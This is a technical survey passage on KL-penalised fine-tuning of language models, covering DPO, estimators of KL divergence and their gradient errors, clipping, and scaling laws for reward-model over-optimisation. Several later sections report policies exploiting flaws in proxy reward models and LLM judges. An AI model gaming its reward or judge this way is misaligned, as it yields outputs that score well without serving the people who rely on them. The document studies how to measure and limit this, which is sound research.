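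The KL penalty limits change only in the policy's own answers to the training prompts, which came from customers, so a policy can stay close to the base on those prompts and still change on others. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. Maximising it is equivalent, up to a constant, to minimising KL(data‖π), the divergence in the other direction, which is large when the model stops giving probability to text that occurs in the data. This difference probably explains why even a very high β was a poor substitute for the pretraining term.

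### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues read the exponential tilt as Bayes' rule and argue that KL-penalised training is a form of statistical inference. Suppose exp(r) is the probability that a text is acceptable, which requires r to be zero or negative. Let this probability be 0.1 for action A, 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C, and let the base policy choose them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Given that the result is acceptable, Bayes' rule then assigns the actions probabilities of 0.27, 0.38 and 0.35.

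One way to sample from this distribution is to draw from the base and keep A one time in ten, B half the time and C nine times in ten. KL-penalised training instead changes the network's weights, searching the policies the network can represent for the one with the smallest divergence from the target. Statisticians call this variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on black-box agents, proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states.

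This view separates the choice of a target distribution from the choice of a method for approximating it. A training run can fail because the reward doesn't capture what people want or because the policy matches the target poorly, and these failures need different fixes. The target also doesn't have to come from a graded reward. For example, to stop a chatbot from cursing, designers could assign zero probability to every text that contains a curse and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

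Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a divergence term, maximising reward collapses the policy onto the highest-reward text. Generative distributional control, which minimises the divergence in the other direction and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success of the KL-penalised method. The comparison shows that the choice of target distribution matters more than the name of the algorithm. But designers still have to define the target, and a poor reward gives a poor target whether the method is described as reinforcement learning or as divergence minimisation.

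The Bayesian reading is least helpful for choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains that a strong penalty gives a modest update from the base, while a weak one treats the evidence as nearly certain. In the example, β = 0.5 counts the evidence twice and changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.36 and 0.59. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 would count it 50 times and put almost all the probability on C. Bayes' rule gives no reason to count one observation 50 times, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on such settings.

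### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the exponential tilt in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(a) = β log [π(a) / π₀(a)] + β log Z

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward. We can compute that reward from the policy and the base, except for the term with Z, which is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

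Human comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, the probability that a rater prefers answer w to answer l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The Z terms cancel, which leaves the DPO loss for a pair in which the rater chose w:

−log σ(β m), where m = log [π(w)/π₀(w)] − log [π(l)/π₀(l)]

The margin m measures how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the other answer. For the three-action policy at β = 1, the log-ratio is 1.32 for C and −0.68 for A, so the margin is 2.00, which equals the difference in their rewards. This margin corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that raters will prefer C to A.

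Training raises the probability of w relative to l, with more weight on pairs the policy ranks wrongly. The policy doesn't need to generate text during training. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting, even though the researchers had barely tuned β for DPO. On a sentiment task with a known reward, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Since both methods have the same optimum in theory, this suggests the PPO runs were further from it.

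*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit, because the base model appears only in the loss. With unlimited data, comparisons that cover every answer, and raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, β would determine the final policy and hence its divergence from the base. With real data sets, β does not fully determine the divergence.

First, the DPO loss depends only on the answers in the data. Suppose raters compare A with C but never see B. The policy with probabilities 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373 has a margin of 2 and a divergence of 0.34 nats. A policy that picks B 90% of the time and splits the rest between A and C in the same proportion has the same margin, and therefore the same loss, but its divergence is 1.19 nats. PPO would penalize the extra choices of B because it samples from the policy during training, which DPO does not do.

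Second, the loss may have no minimum at any finite margin. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison, as is common with expensive human data. If the only rater chose w, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, the predicted probability of that choice is 88% at a margin of 20 nats and 99.3% at 50 nats. With a higher β, the updates weaken at smaller margins, which tends to keep the policy closer to its starting point, but the final divergence also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

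In the sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues gave PPO target divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats, but for DPO they could only choose β, from 0.05 to 5, and measure the resulting divergence on samples after every 100 training steps. Using the same coefficient in both methods doesn't guarantee the same divergence. *REBEL* (2024) used 0.05 as both PPO's KL coefficient and DPO's β in a summarisation comparison, but in PPO the coefficient weights the KL penalty on sampled text, while in DPO it scales the margins on fixed pairs. To keep a DPO policy within 10 nats of its base, designers have to sample from it, measure the divergence, and stop early or try another β if the divergence is too high.

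## 2020–2026: estimating the divergence from samples

To hold a language model to a divergence budget, designers have to measure the divergence, but they can't compute it exactly because the definition sums over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 400 tokens. Training programs therefore estimate the divergence from a modest number of sampled answers. In 2025, several groups showed that an accurate estimate can still make a bad penalty, because training follows the penalty's gradient, not its value.

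### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that are still in common use. For an action a drawn from the policy, let ℓ = log [π(a)/π₀(a)] be its log-ratio and ρ = π₀(a)/π(a) the inverse ratio. The estimators are

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ½ℓ²

k3 = ρ − 1 + ℓ

and the program averages one of them over its samples.

k1 comes straight from the definition, so it is unbiased. It is noisy because it is negative for every action that the policy has made less likely. k2 is never negative and usually less noisy, but it is biased: its average is a different measure of divergence, which nearly equals the KL divergence when the two distributions are close. k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. Over samples from the policy, ρ averages Σ π₀(a) = 1, so the extra term averages zero and k3 is unbiased too. It is also never negative, since log ρ is at most ρ − 1.

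For the three-action policy at β = 1, whose true divergence is 0.34 nats, the values are:

| | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | | |
| k1 | −0.68 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| k2 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| k3 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. When the means differed by 0.1, the true divergence was 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true divergence, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, so measuring the divergence to within 10% would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. When the means differed by 1, the standard deviation of k3 was only slightly lower than that of k1, at 1.7 times the true divergence compared with 2 times, and k2 was 25% too high on average.

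k3 can also have higher variance than k1. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the variance of k3 can be enormous or even infinite when the policy almost never takes an action that the base takes often. Suppose the three-action policy picks C 99.8% of the time and A and B 0.1% each. The true divergence is 2.28 nats. The standard deviation of k1 is 0.37, but that of k3 is 23, because a single sample of A has a k3 value of 692. A batch of 100 samples has an 82% chance of containing only C. In such a batch k1 gives 2.30 and k3 gives 1.40, so k3 will usually understate the divergence when the policy has collapsed.

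*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) also notes that k3 has no theoretical guarantee of lower variance than k1. It proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator instead, which samples the text but computes the divergence at each position exactly, over the whole vocabulary. This removes the noise from the choice of token at that position but requires more computation.

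### Why a good measurement can give a wrong gradient

Let g(a) = ∇log π(a), the change in the network's parameters that most increases the log-probability of action a. Over samples from the policy, g averages zero:

E[g] = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The policy appears twice in the KL divergence, once as the source of the samples and once inside the logarithm. Its gradient therefore has two parts:

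∇KL(π‖π₀) = Σ ∇π(a) ℓ(a) + Σ π(a) ∇ℓ(a) = E[ℓg] + E[g] = E[ℓg]

If a program uses an estimator as a loss, its automatic differentiation works only on the formula. It takes the samples as given and misses the effect of the parameters on which actions come up. For fresh samples, the results are

∇k1 = g, which averages 0

∇k2 = ℓg, which averages ∇KL(π‖π₀)

∇k3 = (1 − ρ)g, which averages −Σ π₀(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇KL(π₀‖π)

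When used as a loss, k1 adds noise without restraining the policy. k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct. k3 penalises the divergence with the two distributions swapped. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) describes this last effect as incidental, because it comes entirely from the term that Schulman added to reduce noise. If he had weighted that term by one half, k3 would still be an unbiased estimate, but the penalty would be half as strong.

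As the three-action example showed, the two directions of KL have different optima at the same β. Tang and Munos confirmed the difference on problems with 100 actions, where training with k3 converged to the optimum for KL(π₀‖π).

Liu and colleagues compare the factors that multiply g, which are ℓ for the intended penalty and 1 − ρ for k3. The two are nearly equal when π is close to π₀. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the base gives it 0.001, ℓ is 6.8 but 1 − ρ is only 0.999, so k3 does little to limit further increases. If the probabilities are swapped, ℓ is −6.8 and 1 − ρ is −899. The policy rarely samples such a token, so the average pull stays moderate, but an update can be huge when it does.

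### Reward or loss

The alternative is to put the estimate in the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their per-token penalty. The program then treats the estimate as a constant, and the reinforcement learning update multiplies it by g. With k1, the average of this product is E[ℓg], which is exactly the intended gradient.

With k3 in the reward, the average is

E[k3 g] = ∇KL(π‖π₀) − ∇KL(π₀‖π)

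Near the base, the two gradients almost cancel, so they do little to restrain the policy. Further away, the penalty can push the policy even further from the base, because k3 is positive for tokens the policy has made much rarer as well as for those it has made more common. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.9 under the base to 0.001 under the policy, k3 gives a penalty of 892β, which pushes the probability down further. k1 would instead give a bonus of 6.8β, which helps raise it again.

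Using k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct expected gradient of KL(π‖π₀), because the ∇KL(π₀‖π) terms from the two cancel. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that this works for any unbiased estimator when the samples are drawn from the current policy.

In a whole answer, an early token affects which tokens come later and therefore how far they diverge from the base, so the correct gradient multiplies each token's g by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. Putting k1 in the reward does this, but a separate loss on each token counts only that token's own log-ratio. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 as a loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward, but they treat the whole answer as a single action. Applying k2 token by token gives only part of the gradient.

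Applying k3 to the whole answer can produce very large values, because k3 includes ρ directly and a log-ratio of −20 nats makes ρ about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adopted k2 to avoid this problem when training language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, and found it the stable choice on Sudoku puzzles.

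### GRPO's penalty

k3 became popular as a loss through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning and DeepSeek later used for its R1 model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the separate network that PPO uses to predict rewards. It subtracts β × k3 from the objective at each token. According to Liu and colleagues, the GRPO paper justified this choice by citing Schulman's point that k3 is unbiased, which is true of its value but not of its gradient.

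GRPO therefore doesn't apply the penalty written in its formula. It also doesn't quite minimise KL(π₀‖π) over whole answers, since that would require texts sampled from the base. Tang and Munos found the same kind of loss in widely used open-source training code and called it a bug.

### How much the error matters in training

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Using k3 as a loss and using the correct token-level gradient gave similar rewards at the same divergence. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the base for the two directions to be nearly equal. The two methods differed greatly when the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence from it. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced KL(π‖π₀), while k3 made little progress.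 Gradients that accounted for later tokens worked best.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with β = 0.5. With k1 as a loss, training was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty, as the theory predicts. Using k2 kept the policy closer to the base than k3 did and gave steadier rewards.

*A Comedy of Estimators* covers more settings. Its main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH data set, using fresh samples and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The gradients in the table are for a single action.

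| Penalty | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | ∇KL(π‖π₀) | stable |
| k1 as loss | 0 | unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in reward | ∇KL(π‖π₀) − ∇KL(π₀‖π) | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 as loss | ∇KL(π₀‖π) | stable |

With k1 as a loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1 and at one lower value, which the paper's text gives as 0.3 and a figure caption as 0.1. The added noise would be expected to destabilize some runs and not others.

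The two stable choices differed in final accuracy. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests with k1 in the reward than with k3 as a loss. Its gain was 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. Llama gained 16% in mathematics and 4% outside it. The correct gradient therefore helped both models, but not consistently more outside the training domain.

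These comparisons hold β fixed but let the divergence vary. Lower values of β gave higher scores with both methods, so part of the gap may come from a difference in how close each method kept the policy to the base distribution. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal divergence and found little difference, although they measured only training reward. In a further Qwen run at β = 0.1, using k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat using it in the loss alone. This is better evidence for the gradient explanation, because the combination has the correct gradient for single actions.

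### Samples from an older policy

All these gradients require samples from the current policy. But programs often make several updates on one batch, or generate text on some machines while training on others, so the samples come from an older policy, π_old.

Using k1 as a loss goes from useless to harmful when the samples come from an earlier policy, π_old. Its average gradient becomes −∇KL(π_old‖π), so minimising the loss pushes the policy away from its recent behaviour. This probably explains why, in *A Comedy of Estimators*, Qwen's training with this loss collapsed at every β when the researchers made four updates per batch. In another test, with β = 0.005 and samples from up to about ten updates earlier, k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss both stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty, even though neither has the exact gradient in that setting.

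The standard correction multiplies each sample by an importance weight, w = π(a)/π_old(a). If the older policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token gets a weight of 1.5. PPO applies such a weight to everything in the reward, including any KL penalty placed there. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO omits the weight from its KL term. They replace k3 with w × k3.

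Their full method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. But the method also clips the importance weights and periodically replaces the base with a newer policy, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the KL term.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports using the same weighted estimator and states that its gradient is unbiased. For a single token, this is easy to check. Since ∇w = wg,

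∇(w k3) = w k3 g + w(1 − ρ)g = wℓg

The terms in ρ cancel for every sample, not just on average. For the token whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.001, the factor before weighting changes from −899 to −6.8. This agrees with the report's remark that the original k3 is worst when the policy gives a token much less probability than the base does.

The correction works only if the program also differentiates w. If it treats w as a constant, the result is still the gradient of KL(π₀‖π). The weight is therefore needed even with fresh samples, when w equals 1 but its gradient isn't zero. The report's claim that the change "eliminates systematic estimation errors" is too strong for whole answers, because a weight on one token doesn't correct for earlier tokens that came from the older policy or account for the token's effect on later ones.

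*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes another fix, called k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2. This gradient is unbiased for single tokens sampled from the current policy, but it is also biased when the samples come from an older policy.

### What clipping does to a budget

Some programs limit each answer's log-ratio to the range from −τ to τ, so that a few extreme samples don't dominate an update. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse how far the objective measured this way can be from the true one. Their bound has three parts:

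- **Sampling error** comes from using only n prompts and K answers to each. It is at most (1 + 2βτ)α, where α = √(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nK) and δ is the chance that the bound fails. More data reduces it.
- **Reward shift error** comes from the reward model's mistakes, and the bound on it grows as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on.
- **Clipping error** is at most β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log-ratios. More data doesn't reduce it.

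A higher τ increases the sampling error and reduces the clipping error. The bound is lowest when clipping affects a fraction 2α of the answers. With four answers to each prompt and δ = 0.05, that fraction is about 4% for 10,000 prompts and about 14% for 1,000. With ten prompts, the formula sets τ to zero, which removes the KL term. The formula minimises a bound on measurement error, so it doesn't determine how much divergence is acceptable.

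Clipping matters for a budget because it caps the penalty on any answer at βτ. Suppose 90% of answers have a log-ratio of 1 nat and 10% have a log-ratio of 40. The true divergence is 4.9 nats, but with τ = 5 the clipped average is 1.4. A controller that compares this average with a target of 1.4 nats would leave β unchanged, even if the log-ratio of 40 rose to 400. Clipping large positive log-ratios can understate the divergence by any amount, while clipping very negative ones can overstate it by at most exp(−τ), or 0.007 nats at τ = 5, because the policy rarely samples such answers.

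Clipping can also change which policy scores highest. In the three-action example with β = 1 and τ = 1, always picking C scores 2 − 1 = 1.00, compared with 0.80 for the exponential tilt. Without clipping, always picking C scores −0.30 and the tilt scores 0.68. A clipped penalty doesn't enforce a KL budget unless large log-ratios are rare, which designers can check by recording the unclipped values.

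### Reading a reported KL curve

Many papers plot the estimated divergence during training. Lambert notes that practitioners watch this curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A low value is harder to interpret because it may be an average per token rather than per answer. It may also come from clipped log-ratios, or from k3 in a batch that contains none of the answers the policy now rarely produces. If k1 and k3 are computed on the same large batch and still disagree, the likely causes are rare samples or a mismatch in sampling.

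The source of the samples also matters. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, k3 still gives a plausible non-negative number but estimates neither KL divergence. k1 makes this problem easier to detect. Its average can fall below zero by chance, but if it stays negative over many samples, the texts can't have come from the policy whose probabilities the program is using. They may come from an older policy, or from generation software that computes slightly different probabilities.

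The divergence curve can be accurate and stay low even when the penalty isn't working. With k1 as a loss, the penalty can have no effect on average, and a low learning rate or a short run may be all that keeps the divergence small. The simplest way to check is to compare the run with one at β = 0. The curve is also an average over prompts, so the divergence on some prompts can be much larger.

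## 2022–2024: how true reward changes as divergence grows

To judge how much divergence is too much, designers need to know how true reward changes as the policy moves away from its base, in addition to measuring divergence accurately. Researchers began to measure that change systematically in 2022.

### The square-root relation

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chatbots of up to 52 billion parameters against reward models fitted to human judgements. The reward-model score was roughly linear in √KL during training. The KL penalty had little effect on this relationship. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so it usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward.

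They explain the lines by considering a small change to the base policy. The divergence is zero at the base and can't be negative, so it grows with the square of the change. Reward grows in proportion to the change, because nobody has optimised the base for reward. Reward therefore grows in proportion to √KL.

The exponential tilt also gives the slope. Let s = 1/β, and let V be the variance of reward under the base. For a small tilt the variance stays close to V, so mean reward rises by about sV and the divergence by about s²V/2. Eliminating s gives

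gain ≈ √(2V × KL)

In the three-action example, V is 0.44:

| β | KL (nats) | Actual gain | √(2V × KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| near 0 | 2.30 | 1.60 | 1.42 |

The formula is within 2% at β = 10 but 16% too low at β = 0.5. The variance rises to 0.73 at β = 1, where the policy divides its choices fairly evenly, then falls to zero as the policy concentrates on C. Near 2.30 nats, the formula still predicts a gain of about 0.31 points of reward per extra nat, but the actual gain is close to zero.

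If rewards under the base follow a Gaussian distribution, tilting shifts the mean without changing the variance, so the formula is exact at any divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if responses have independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the base can gain more than σ√(2K). Roughly Gaussian scores may explain Bai and colleagues' straight lines better than small changes do, since a divergence of tens of nats is not small.

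Those lines show the score the policy was trained to raise, not true reward. As a check, Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained policies against one of the two. The two models' scores matched early in training, but later the unused model gave lower scores than the one used for training. Larger reward models were more robust. Crowdworkers' ratings also fell short of the improvement the reward models predicted.

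### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring true reward throughout many training runs would require an enormous number of human judgements. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score, called the gold reward, as the true reward. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels.

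They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. The reinforcement learning used PPO, with no KL penalty in the main experiments. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the base and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Under both methods, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. With d = √KL, the curves that fitted the gold reward R best were

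best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

R is the gain over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants a and b, which the paper calls α and β, have separate values for each method. The constant a measures how fast gold reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimisation bends the curve down. The reinforcement learning curve can't be accurate very close to the initial policy, because its slope there would be infinite.

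The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues suggest a different cause for each constant. If the proxy equals true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for high noise. When the noise and true reward have equal variance, true reward rises by an average of half a point for each point of proxy score gained. This lowers a, but true reward would still keep rising. They attribute the decline, and hence b, mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if no answer in that data was too long, the proxy may have learned that longer answers are better.

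### Where the peak lies

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

| | d at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a/2b | a²/4b |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(a/b − 1) | b exp(a/b − 1) |

The best-of-n peak is at d = a/2b, though a figure caption in the paper gives this as the peak's height. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and falls back to zero at 25 nats. Halving b would move the peak to 25 nats and double its height.

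Larger proxies had a lower b under both methods, and for reinforcement learning the same value of a worked for every proxy size. With a larger proxy, the peak was therefore higher and came at a larger divergence. Training proxies on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though a and b followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times during training did not.

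The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. If this holds generally, designers could locate the peak with a small policy, though two sizes are not much evidence that it does.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training should also delay the decline. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a new reward model every time. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

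R = d (a − b log d + b log k)

so extra rounds add b d log k. Gao and colleagues offer this as a calculation, not a measured result.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape for methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. It measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

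### The divergence of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n changes no weights, and under one condition its divergence depends only on n. Let u be the fraction of the base's answers that score below a given answer. If no two answers tie, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for answers from the base. The best of n answers has the largest of n such values, which has density n uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies an answer's probability by n uⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

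KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u]

Under the density n uⁿ⁻¹, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.17 nats for n = 64. Doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats, so reaching large divergences takes an impractical number of samples. Only the order of the rewards matters, so rescaling them doesn't change the result. Best-of-n also gives every prompt the same divergence, which a single KL penalty coefficient β can't ensure.

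The derivation treats answers as continuous. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* states that the formula is exact when no single answer has positive probability under the base. Language models produce discrete texts, however, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for these the formula is only an upper bound. If the base has only two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 2 = 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n grows. In the three-action example, best-of-64 picks C 99.9% of the time and has a divergence of 2.29 nats, while the formula gives 3.17.

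The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely answer. If δ is one in a million, the formula is within 0.01 nats at n = 64. It is therefore reliable for long answers but not for short ones, such as "yes" or "no", which the model repeats often.

With Gaussian scores, best-of-n also gains nearly as much proxy reward as its divergence allows. Best-of-64 gains about 2.34 standard deviations, while the most any policy could gain at the same 3.17 nats is 2.52. But it nearly stops producing low-scoring answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* bounds the divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π), by n − 1 − log n, which is 59 nats for n = 64.

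Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it, so a budget in nats found for one method doesn't carry over to the other. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as it does when steps all point the same way. Some of the change may be in style or wording that affects neither gold nor proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

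### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

In theory, a KL penalty should increase the proxy reward gained per nat of divergence. It discourages changes that add divergence without adding proxy reward, and its optimal policy, an exponential tilt of the base distribution, has the highest expected proxy reward possible at its divergence. Whether true reward also improves depends on whether the extra proxy reward reflects better outputs or errors in the proxy.

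Gao and colleagues tested the effect of a KL penalty on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, using a proxy reward model of the same size. At a given divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy reward than runs without one, but their gold reward was not measurably higher. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, so its effect was "akin to early stopping". They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

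A recent test with newer models supports the same conclusion. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge and tried penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. The policies all exploited the judge's faults to a similar degree, according to a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues' result is direct evidence against this as a general rule.

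The best evidence that a penalty can do more comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions, stopped every run early, and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the models' answers with reference answers.

| Model size | Win rate without a penalty | Win rate with a KL penalty |
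|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If the penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, these columns should be about equal. The penalised runs had some advantage because the researchers searched for the best coefficient at each size, but gaps of 4 to 9 points are hard to explain that way alone. Gao and colleagues may have reached a different result from Ackermann and colleagues partly because they used PPO, which already limits each update. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch without such a limit, so an explicit penalty could have a larger effect.

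Ackermann and colleagues also found that policies at the same divergence can differ in quality. In a summarisation task with a gold reward model, they periodically replaced the base in the penalty with the current policy. If each round were optimised exactly, i rounds would produce the same policy as a fixed penalty of β/i towards the original base, so a weaker fixed penalty should do equally well. But the moving base gave higher gold reward at a given divergence than any fixed β they tried. They attribute this to training settling in regions where small changes to the network barely affect the reward and the proxy is more accurate.

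Other methods also improve on the curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) restricts the policy to the kinds of answers in the reward model's training data. This avoided over-optimisation at divergences beyond the point where policies with a KL penalty began to decline. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjust the reward to allow for errors in the proxy. Their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO. Gao and colleagues' curves therefore describe particular training methods rather than a fixed limit on the true reward attainable at a given divergence.

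With newer reward models, the decline can be very small. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with β = 0.005 and measured quality with two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, although 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. In a run with β = 0.001, gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.05. They credit the penalty with limiting the drift, but they did not compare the runs at equal divergence, so early stopping could produce the same pattern.

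### Choosing a budget from a curve

To find a budget, designers can train once with a weak penalty, save the policy at several divergences, and measure each version's true reward. The best budget is somewhat below the peak, because the reward curve is nearly flat there. Under either of Gao and colleagues' formulas, stopping at 80% of the peak value of d, the square root of the divergence, requires 64% of the peak's divergence and loses at most 4% of the gain.

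For best-of-n, one set of samples is enough for the whole curve. Suppose designers draw N answers to a prompt, rank them from worst to best by proxy score, and measure the true reward of each. The answer in position k is the best of a random group of n with probability

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n answers from N. Averaging the true rewards with these weights estimates the result of best-of-n. With four answers and n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The same measurements serve for every n up to N.

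Aouad and colleagues prove that M comparisons can support a gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Equating this with the limit from divergence suggests a budget of roughly log(pM) nats, so ten times as much data would justify only 2.3 more nats. Because p is unknown, this rule can guide increases in the budget as data grows but can't set its initial value.

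They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward increased almost linearly with √log M. A linear fit in log M was almost as good in several settings, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M clearly did not fit. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted samples instead of training a policy, and they tested the height of the peak but not the recommended budget.

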